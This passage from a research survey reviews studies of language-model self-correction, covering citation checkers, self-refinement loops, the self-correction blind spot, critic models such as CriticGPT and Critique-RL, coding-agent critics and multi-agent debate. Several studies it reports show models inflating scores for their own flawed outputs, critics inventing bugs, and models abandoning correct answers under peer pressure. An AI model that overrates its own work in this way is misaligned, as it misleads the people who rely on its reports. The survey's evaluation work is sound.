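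In *LLMLagBench*, refusal rates on questions past the models' apparent cutoffs ranged from 13% for a small Gemma 3 model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A checker that declines to judge a true statement leaves it unchanged, but one that always answers may contradict it. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) distinguishes outdated knowledge, where the model has an old answer that conflicts with the text, from missing knowledge, where it has only a general sense of what is plausible.

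In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 70.07% of claims from before 2024, but only 48.74% of more recent ones. The two groups contain different claims, so part of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty. The figures also don't separate true claims the model rejected from false ones it accepted.

Tests of citation checkers distinguish these two kinds of mistake. Scientific conferences have begun to screen papers for references that a language model invented. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on references that were real, invented, or altered in details such as the authors or venue. Most of the checkers had no access to the web or a database.

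| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

An editor who deleted every reference DeepSeek flagged would lose 70% of the real ones. Nearly all the real references in this test were papers from 2021 to 2023, so recency can't explain most of these false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that recency adds to the problem, because most models were more likely to flag papers published after their cutoff. Reminding a model of its cutoff reduced this flagging, but mostly because the model declined to judge instead.

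Letting GPT-5.1 search databases helped it catch more faulty references, but also led it to flag more real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, even though no database lists every paper. It worked much better to have a conventional program look up each reference first and pass only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This caught 99.0% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. These figures are a best case, because Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test.

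### When people want the standard form

Replacing an unusual form is sometimes useful. A person searching a newspaper archive will usually type a modern spelling and may miss pages that use the old one. Ehrmann and colleagues designed their correction competition for this kind of search. Their reference texts do not preserve the long s, and their scoring ignores capitals and punctuation. They still object to a model that silently modernises vocabulary, because that alters a historical source. Gómez Rey and colleagues likewise suggest that normalised text might suit the general public, but not scholars who need the original wording. An archive could serve both groups by searching the corrected text and displaying the original.

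Even with scoring designed for search, the competition's systems often overcorrected pages that already had few errors. To detect this, Ehrmann and colleagues also scored each passage +1 if correction improved it, −1 if correction made it worse and 0 if nothing changed, then averaged the scores. If a system greatly improved 10 bad passages and slightly harmed 90 good ones, its total error rate could fall, but its average score would be −0.8.

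A model's predictions can also help recover unusual words, as when an editor recognises a garbled drug name. In the Mandarin experiments by Fang and colleagues, the original transcripts contained 79.3% of the spoken nouns, a measure called noun recall. A plain request for correction cut this to 55.1%, while the full method, which includes checks before and after each edit, raised it to 81.1%. Both used the same language model, so the loss came from how the system used it.

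Instructions to preserve unusual forms have helped to varying degrees. McGuire raised the share of fillers that Whisper kept from 2.5% to 40.8% with a prompt containing "um", "uh" and some words from the story. But prompts of this kind also made Whisper invent text, and one such prompt led it to end the transcript of a learner's story with a farewell to the viewers of an online video.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measured how models' internal activity differed between paired sentences in African American English and standard English, then added that difference while the models were running. This shifted the models towards matching the dialect of the text about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and further training.

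Lighter cleaning can also avoid much of the loss. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam lowercased transcripts and expanded colloquial forms but kept hesitations, listener responses and punctuation. On the telephone and call-centre recordings, every classifier's score stayed within 0.013 of its score on the original text.

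## Models revising their own answers

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its own answer without an outside source to check, such as a recording or a database. The reviser has the same prior as the generator because they are the same model, and any repairs have to come from looking at the same question again.

### The self-refinement loop

Models usually revise their own answers in a loop. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version, in which one model generates an answer, critiques and scores it, and then revises it. The system keeps the revision only if the model scores it higher than the previous version, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds. In other versions, the model itself decides whether to keep its earlier answer.

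Early results looked good. In 2023, a method called RCI improved results by about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Another method, Self-Refine, raised scores from 44% to 67% on a test in which a model must write a text using about 30 given concepts.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced both gains to the design of the tests. RCI used the known right answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Self-Refine's feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put a full explanation of the task into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in a single call, and adding Self-Refine's correction step lowered the score to 75.1%.

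### What GPT-4's totals imply

Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K questions with and without the known answers, or *labels*.

| | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| First answers | 191 |
| After one round without labels | 183 |
| After two rounds without labels | 178 |
| When labels decided which answers to revise | 195 |

From these totals, Reitich derives limits on how many answers were repaired and how many were damaged. In the first round without labels, GPT-4 damaged eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine answers were initially wrong, so it repaired between 0 and 9 and damaged between 8 and 17. The damage rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, while the repair rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

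With labels, GPT-4 could not damage any right answers, so the gain of four means it repaired exactly four of the nine wrong ones. The run with labels ended with 12 more right answers than the first round without labels, and damage accounts for at least eight of those 12. GPT-4 started with 21 right answers for every wrong one, so the break-even condition allowed little damage.

The losses were larger where wrong answers looked plausible. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards another option, since the wrong options often seem relevant to the question. When labels were used to identify wrong answers, accuracy rose to 89.7%, but part of that gain needs no skill at correction, because ruling out one wrong option improves the odds of even a guess.

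How much accuracy a model lost by revising its answers depended on the prompt's wording. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points when asked to report any serious problems, but only 0.5 when asked to verify the answer and explain. None of the three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried improved on the first answers.

More recent results are mixed. When Zhang had 29 open models revise their answers, accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also tried five revision prompts on the reading questions with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least. Prompts that pressed the model to change its answer added more new errors than corrections.

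### Preference for one's own style

Self-refinement requires a model to tell a better version of its answer from a worse one. Xu and colleagues tested this by having six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translate sentences from four languages into English, then score and revise their own translations for ten rounds. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their translations higher and higher scores, but the translations did not improve on an automatic measure that compares them with human ones.

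GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its first translation read "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which reverses the result. After two revisions, the translation read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which still reversed the result. GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to 0, the highest possible, but a human rater gave both versions −11.

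The gap between the model's score and the true quality would grow somewhat even without favouritism. The loop keeps a revision only if its score rises, so it tends to select versions that the model happens to overrate. Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples has the same effect. The Mixtral model overrated a single translation of its own by 12.4 points on average, but overrated the one it scored highest out of 32 by 18.5.

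A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that models prefer their own style. Xu and colleagues had a different system translate 100 sentences, and GPT-4 and Gemini scored these translations too harshly. GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 then each reworded the translations in their own style, without trying to improve them. Quality fell, but all three models overrated the text more, or underrated it less, than before. A general preference for fluent English could also explain this result, since each model scored only its own rewording. In a self-refinement loop, either preference would favour smooth revisions over accurate ones.

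The models could correct errors when they didn't have to find them themselves. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's feedback with feedback from a program that had access to the human translation. The program marked the location, type and severity of each error but did not supply the correct wording. All three models then improved over successive rounds, and GPT-4 correctly wrote that the mice "were diabetic".

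### The self-correction blind spot

Style can't explain why a model would leave "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected in its own reply but correct it in a user's message. Tsui ran that kind of test on 14 models that do not write long reasoning before they answer. The material included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, and 448 solutions in which other language models had made real mistakes. For each model, Tsui calculated

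blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error, but 21% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 64.5%.

The 64.5% figure applies to errors that someone else inserted into the model's answers. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models were able to catch at least that share, but the rest may have been too hard for them. Presenting a model's work as someone else's would therefore probably repair far fewer real errors than the 64.5% suggests.

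Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of output from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Two of the three test sets involved mathematics, but almost none of the training examples did. The model had therefore probably learned to recheck its answers rather than learned more mathematics.

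Models without this training sometimes correct themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* describes a test in which researchers altered the opening of a model's own GSM8K solution and let it continue. Llama 3.3 70B still solved 43% of the problems, compared with 96% without the alteration. Three smaller models solved only 9% to 12%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 89%.

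### Role labels

A chat model's input is a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, a software tool, the system or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether this label alone affects correction. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, under a different label.

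The table shows how often models explicitly said that the claim was wrong. Each row covers 30 problems.

| Model and task | In own reasoning only | Also from user | Also from tool | Also in stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
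| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Chen and colleagues found that at least one new label clearly helped in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task they tried. Repeating the claim also shows which claim needs checking, but this explains little of the effect. When they repeated the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning, the rate rose by only about 7 points, which could be chance. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%.

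However, the new labels barely changed the final answers. The models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the false claim, so relabelling mainly affected whether they reported the error. Relabelling would make an agent's mistakes easier for a person to notice, but the agent would not correct many more of them.

A further experiment by Chen and colleagues did find an effect on final answers. They took problems that Qwen had solved correctly and inserted a false claim either in its reasoning or under another label, such as stored memory. Qwen adopted the claim in its final answer 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it appeared under another label. But adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat its stored memory as true raised the rate for memory from 3.3% to 70%.

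Chen and colleagues therefore agree with Tsui that models challenge the same false statement more often when it appears to come from outside, but they disagree about how much the word "Wait" matters. Chen and colleagues put "Wait" before a claim in a user message and found that the message usually worked at least as well without it, so they regard the message's label as the main cause. But Tsui had put "Wait" in the model's own reply, where the label did not change. Tsui also measured the models' internal activity and found that "Wait" hardly moved it in the direction associated with a change of speaker. Apparently, both the label and the word can trigger correction, through largely separate routes.

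### Reflection in reasoning models

Training leads *reasoning models* to write long working before they answer, often with second attempts and remarks such as "Wait". Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 named the false claim every time, even when the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning.

Rechecking a finished answer adds little. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another language model to find each point where a solution reached a possible answer, and treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

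That 2% doesn't measure how often the models fix wrong answers, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right, and one solution can contain several reflections. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. So these models spoiled few right answers but also corrected few wrong ones.

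Kang and colleagues did not count errors that a model fixed before it reached its first answer. Much of the benefit of training on corrections may come from these early fixes. *FoE* (2026) provides some evidence for this. When researchers inserted a signal that an early step was wrong, a reasoning model corrected 67.1% of the errors in its first solution. In later solutions in the same chain of reasoning, refusals and false corrections became more common than real corrections.

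*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checks that two models made after answering. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ fixed none and damaged three. In most cases, the check largely repeated the earlier reasoning. The researchers then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to fix its answer, cut off its output after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to ask what had caused the mistake and what the alternatives were. This corrected some of the answers.

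A separate request to revise can do more, at least on harder questions. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27% of its wrong answers to questions about cause and effect and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a gain of 7.3 points. On GSM8K, where it was already right 92% of the time, it corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones. This result is hard to interpret because the model reached its length limit in about half of its first attempts, so some second attempts may have finished interrupted work instead of correcting mistakes.

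### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also reward a model for correcting itself. SCoRe, a 2024 method, applied *reinforcement learning* to an answer and its revision. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that a 2025 method called S²R trained checking and correcting as separate skills, and that the results suggest reinforcement learning teaches self-correction better than imitating examples does.

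Rewarding the final answer does not by itself teach a model to correct its mistakes, because the model can earn the reward by answering well the first time and repeating the answer. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) addresses this problem in a model that writes code to reproduce charts. In the first stage of training, the model received a fixed first attempt and earned rewards only for its revision. In the second stage, it trained on both attempts. The two stages together worked better than either alone. The model's first attempts also improved during the first stage, although they earned no reward.

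Kang and colleagues found the same side effect with training by imitation. They fine-tuned two models on correct solutions that stopped at the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on solutions with six answers than after training on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

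A rise in final accuracy after such training therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to correct itself. Showing that would require measuring the repair and damage rates before and after training. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) selects a model's own successful critiques as training examples, then uses reinforcement learning to reward effective reflection. This improved both accuracy and correction, but models with about 1.5 billion parameters gained little. The paper acknowledges that a trained model may sometimes over-correct by trying to fix valid reasoning. The method also needs known right answers to select the critiques.

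### Whether a second pass needs new information

Some researchers argue that a second pass cannot help unless it brings new information. Let X be the question, Y the right answer and A the model's first answer. The model produced A from X, using only what it already knew and some random choices. So for anyone who has X, A contains no further information about Y:

H(Y | X, A) = H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the *entropy* of Y given X, a measure of how much uncertainty about the right answer remains after seeing the question. The equation means that seeing the first answer as well doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Huang and colleagues make the argument informally. If the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be the best the model can do with that prompt, and asking for a review may only distract the model.

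The equation is correct, but it has little bearing on tasks that require working out. An arithmetic problem such as 17 × 24 completely determines its answer, so H(Y | X) is zero before anyone starts to calculate. People and models still get such problems wrong because they can have all the information they need and fail to use it correctly. A second pass can provide more computation even when it adds no information.

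*Reflection or Re-Generation?* uses the argument to explain why models fail to improve, but its experiment shows that the argument can't be the whole explanation. People and models answered multiple-choice maths questions and guessed the star ratings of film reviews, then saw their answers again and could change them, without receiving any new information.

| | Maths questions right | Squared error in film ratings |
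|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.1% → 78.7% | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 81.5% | 1.59 → 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 1.79 → 1.94 |
| People, on average | 83.0% → 88.0% | 2.43 → 2.00 |

People improved on both tasks. They may have rushed their first answers, which would confirm that more thought can help without new facts. The models did about as well on the maths questions as they would have by answering afresh, and their film ratings got worse. The film ratings fit the argument better, because a review doesn't fully determine how many stars its writer gave.

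*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives a different proof that self-checking may provide no evidence. It assumes that the checker's verdict depends only on the answer and on blind spots the checker shares with the generator. Under that assumption, repeating the check adds no evidence, even if the model approves its answer ten times. But the assumption excludes a checker that redoes the calculation and gets a different result. The proof therefore applies only when the check does no independent work, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

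*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks whose answers are easy to check with tasks whose answers are hard to check. The easiest to check was SAT, in which the model has to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the formula. The hard-to-check questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in multiple-choice form. The repair and damage rates below follow from the study's counts.

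| Model | SAT accuracy | r | d | Exam accuracy | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% | 6% | 10% → 13% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% | 11% → 14% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% | 1% | 14% → 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% | 1% | 17% → 24% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on exam) | 97% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34% → 35% | 16% | 27% |

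The SAT results show that a second pass can help even without new information. Using only the original formula, the models fixed at least half of their errors and changed few right answers to wrong ones.

Accuracy also rose on the exam, but for a different reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 had so few right first answers that it gained overall despite losing 77% of them. Its second answers were right 23% of the time after a right first answer and 12% after a wrong one, so it was doing little more than guessing again.

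Stav and colleagues did not test whether the models could have done as well on SAT by generating fresh answers with the same amount of computation, so their result shows that extra computation can repair errors, but not that revision is the best use of it.

Explicit rules are not enough if the model can't readily check them. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions that had a tempting wrong answer and were not copied from existing psychological tests. Three of the eight models also judged the results. When a question failed, the system told the model, which then explained the failure and tried again.

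The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the system kept every question that had passed, much as in GPT-4's run with labels. In 81% of the failures that Weatherhead and colleagues could classify, the new question had the same fault as the old one. A model has to recall existing questions to judge whether a trick question is original, whereas it can verify a logical formula line by line.

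### Are stronger models' errors harder to fix?

Li suggests that stronger models make deeper mistakes, so they should fix a smaller share of them on a second look. In Li's single-pass test, DeepSeek-Chat fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), compared with 27% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for Claude 3 Haiku. But with only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models.

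The counts from Stav and colleagues are also inconclusive. On open-ended questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate model but fixed only 9% of its errors, compared with 14% to 24% for the other four. On BBEH's multiple-choice questions, it fixed 25% of its errors, a larger share than three of the other models did, and on SAT it fixed all of them. A strong model's remaining errors can be easy to fix when it can check its answer against the question.

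Models that recognise more of their errors don't necessarily fix more of them. When Li asked the models whether their wrong answers were correct, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet they fixed similar shares. Claude probably fixed many answers by solving the problem again, without identifying what had gone wrong. Li also asked each model to locate its mistake, then try again using that location as a hint. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude's from 29% to 13%, perhaps because the hints pointed to the wrong step. DeepSeek fixed eight errors instead of five, a difference too small to mean much.

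## Feedback and answers from another model

A second model can comment on the generator's output or show the generator its own answer to the same question. Either may supply something the generator missed, but either may also be wrong and lead the generator to abandon a correct answer.

### What a critic has to do

A critic has to detect that an output is wrong, identify why, and explain the problem in a way the reviser can act on. It can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a critic that flags every faulty program but identifies the wrong line as the cause won't help the reviser fix many of them.

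Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested the effects of the critic and the reviser separately on writing tasks. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the same reviser, a judge model rated the critiques higher, but the revisions were on average little better. When they kept the same critiques and used a larger reviser, it followed the advice more closely and improved the text more.

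### CriticGPT

Developers train chat models partly on human ratings of their answers, and the training goes wrong if the raters overlook mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI built to help raters by critiquing answers. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the answer.

Training the critic required programs with known mistakes. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code, aiming for bugs that it missed at least once in three tries. The contractors then rated several critiques of the same program, recording whether each one caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or included invented bugs or trivial complaints,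 and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to earn high scores from that model.

Raters could judge critiques against the known bug. Without one, they might favour a critique for its style or have trouble checking an obscure claim. Raters did agree less often about critiques of unaltered code, and training on those ratings produced worse critics.

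Raters preferred model-written critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time on programs containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, and more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. The sample of ChatGPT's own mistakes includes only those that a person had already caught, so it leaves out the errors people need the most help with.

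CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but invented more too. To control this balance, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques.

In a further test, contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them and less often adding new ones. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, and their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working without help. The contractors therefore contributed mostly by filtering. None of these results show how many programs a reviser would have fixed or broken by following the critiques.

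### Rewarding a critic for the revision

Training can instead reward a critic for the results of its advice. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Critique-RL*, using maths problems with known answers.

The simplest reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Critics trained this way became too cautious. They did less damage, but their repair rate hardly improved. Xi and colleagues also tried subtracting the first answer's score, so that a repair scored 1, damage scored −1 and anything else scored 0. The result was much the same, as one would expect, because the first answer's score is fixed before the critic starts writing, so subtracting it doesn't change which critique gets the highest reward.

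Another reward gave 1 for a repair, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right and 0 for a wrong final answer. This made the critics too aggressive, because a repair gained 1 and a damaged answer lost only 0.2. A critic could damage nearly five right answers for every repair and still increase its total reward. The critics repaired more answers but did not damage fewer right ones.

With all of these rewards, the critics got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. Critique-RL therefore starts with a stage that trains judgement alone. The critic earns 1 when its verdict on the first answer is correct, whatever happens to the revision. The second stage uses the reward

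(1 if the revised answer is right) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right) − β₂ × (distance from the stage-one critic)

The last two terms, weighted by β₁ and β₂, discourage the critic from losing the judgement it learned in the first stage. For Qwen2.5-7B, Xi and colleagues report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks.

This method needs known answers, which creative writing doesn't have. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues instead used a judge model that reads the task, first draft, critique and revision. It gives a score based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved. A judge that looked only at the revision could credit the critic for improvements the reviser made for other reasons.

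They then gave Qwen3-8B different kinds of feedback on the same drafts, which had an average score of 72.33 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Critic trained with the full reward | +2.78 |
| Critic trained only on the quality of the revision | +2.11 |
| Critic trained only on the quality of the critique | +1.90 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
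| No critique | +0.97 |
| Trained critic's comments on a different draft | +0.55 |

The trained critic has only 8 billion parameters, but its advice raised scores more than advice from a far larger model. About a third of that gain would have come from a second attempt without any critique. Comments written for a different draft led to worse results than no comments at all. These results are average scores from an automatic evaluator, so they don't show how many good drafts got worse.

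### Feedback during long coding tasks

A critic that comments while a coding agent works through a long task has to judge unfinished work. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that reviews the agent's work every few turns, and also when the agent gets stuck, runs into errors or announces that it has finished. The critic either lets the agent continue or writes a note about one problem, with evidence, a correction and a criterion for deciding when it is fixed.

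A separate call to the critic model, the *audit*, accepts or rejects each note before the agent sees it. A second audit decides when to close the note, because an agent can take advice without solving the problem. In one example, the agent added the safeguard the critic had suggested, but the required test still failed.

The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B solved, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic.

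| Benchmark | No critic | Critic without audits | Critic with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

The audits accounted for about two thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half of the gain on DeepSWE. On SWE-Bench Pro, their effect was smaller than the variation between runs.

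Mei and colleagues also compared four agents of different strengths. They counted a *rescue* when an agent solved a task that it had never solved without the critic, and a *regression* when it failed a task that it had always solved without the critic. Stronger models had higher rates of both, and weaker models rarely regressed. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger models act on feedback more readily, whether or not they need it. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some of these changes would have happened without a critic. But if the pattern is real, unnecessary advice is more likely to make a strong agent fail than a weak one.

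A model can also benefit from critiquing its own work. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each scored 6.2 points higher when they acted as their own critics. Well-timed reviews and follow-up can therefore help a model use what it already knows, although the reviews also gave these agents extra computation. On the two benchmarks where the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B solved any tasks, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own critiques and at least 12.4 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's. It solved no DeepSWE tasks with any critic.

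Reitich's experiment on program revision shows how much harm a second model's material can do. Of 357 programs that passed their tests before revision, 28 (7.8%) failed afterwards when the reviser worked without help, and 100 (28.0%) failed when it had a helper artifact from another model. The helper would have had to bring about 72 extra repairs to offset the extra failures. Llama also went wrong when it followed Mistral's faulty arithmetic.

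A reliable test can prevent this kind of loss by showing which programs to leave alone. In *A-PROS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) submitted programs to Codeforces, a contest website that runs each entry on hidden tests, and used a critic only when an entry failed. After up to three revisions, GPT-5 had solved between 85 and 90 of 367 problems, depending on the critic, up from 39, and GPT-4 had solved between 31 and 38, up from 15.

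GPT-5 repaired 14% to 16% of its failures and broke none of its correct programs, because the process stopped as soon as the website accepted a program. Its total varied by only five problems across three quite different critics, so the website's verdicts and the extra attempts may account for much of the gain. In a separate test on 47 problems, systems that kept a record of earlier attempts solved 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points more than systems that started afresh each time, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few problems.

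### Models that read one another's answers

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Each model can therefore use the others' answers to correct its own, unlike in a panel that votes without exchanging answers.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured what peers contribute when a model revises its answer. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of these went to a second round, which gives 5,200 individual answers. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions, once after reconsidering alone, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

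The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so many changes in a debate would happen without the debate. To isolate the effect of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when the copy reconsidered alone. They called it *conformity* when the copy switched to a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen, which happened 960 times.

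| First answer | Number | Switched to a peer's right answer | Switched to a peer's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,466 | n/a | 295 (20.1%) |
| Wrong | 1,811 | 349 (19.3%) | 316 (17.4%) |

The repair and damage rates are nearly equal. Conformity produced a net gain of 54 right answers only because more of the first answers were wrong than right. At the same rates, a group that started above 49% accuracy would have ended with fewer right answers.

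These rates depend on the peers' answers. Of the 1,811 wrong answers, 891 came from copies with no correct peer, so conformity could not repair them. When at least one peer was right, the repair rate was 38%. Hao and colleagues also compared cases in which the same number of peers supported the copy's first answer. Among these, switches from wrong to right were 8.75 points more common than switches from right to wrong, so GPT-4o had some ability to recognise the better answer.

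The number of correct peers mattered much more. In one experiment, Hao and colleagues gave a copy four peers and used the known answers to control how many were right, from none to three. They ran 250 cases for each number.

| Correct peers out of four | Accuracy after seeing them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer against a wrong majority added only 8.4 points, while a second added 47.2.

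Debate also helped the individual copies more than it helped their group vote. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after the copies reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read one another's reasoning. But when the five copies voted, the group got 77.35% of all 4,900 questions right in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the peers' reasoning corrected 107 group answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more tokens. A vote on the first answers, with no second round, got 76.22% right.

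A peer's wrong answer can mislead a model more often when it comes with a plausible argument. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64.4% of the time when the peer only stated it and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible argument. Adding the argument raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. GPT-4o's rates are much higher than one would expect in an ordinary debate because of how the cases were selected.

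Debate can also make models less accurate at checking answers. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), groups of three small models judged whether solutions to problems were correct, then criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Accuracy fell in every configuration tested.

### When a correct model gives way

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested how models respond when they see how many peers disagree with them but not the peers' arguments. The models, mostly small open ones, answered a multiple-choice question, saw how many peers had chosen a different option, and answered again. When asked why an ice cube melts in a person's hand, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. After seeing that all three peers had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer.

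Models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer as when the panel was divided. A model that is alone in being correct is therefore more likely to keep its answer if the other models give different wrong answers.

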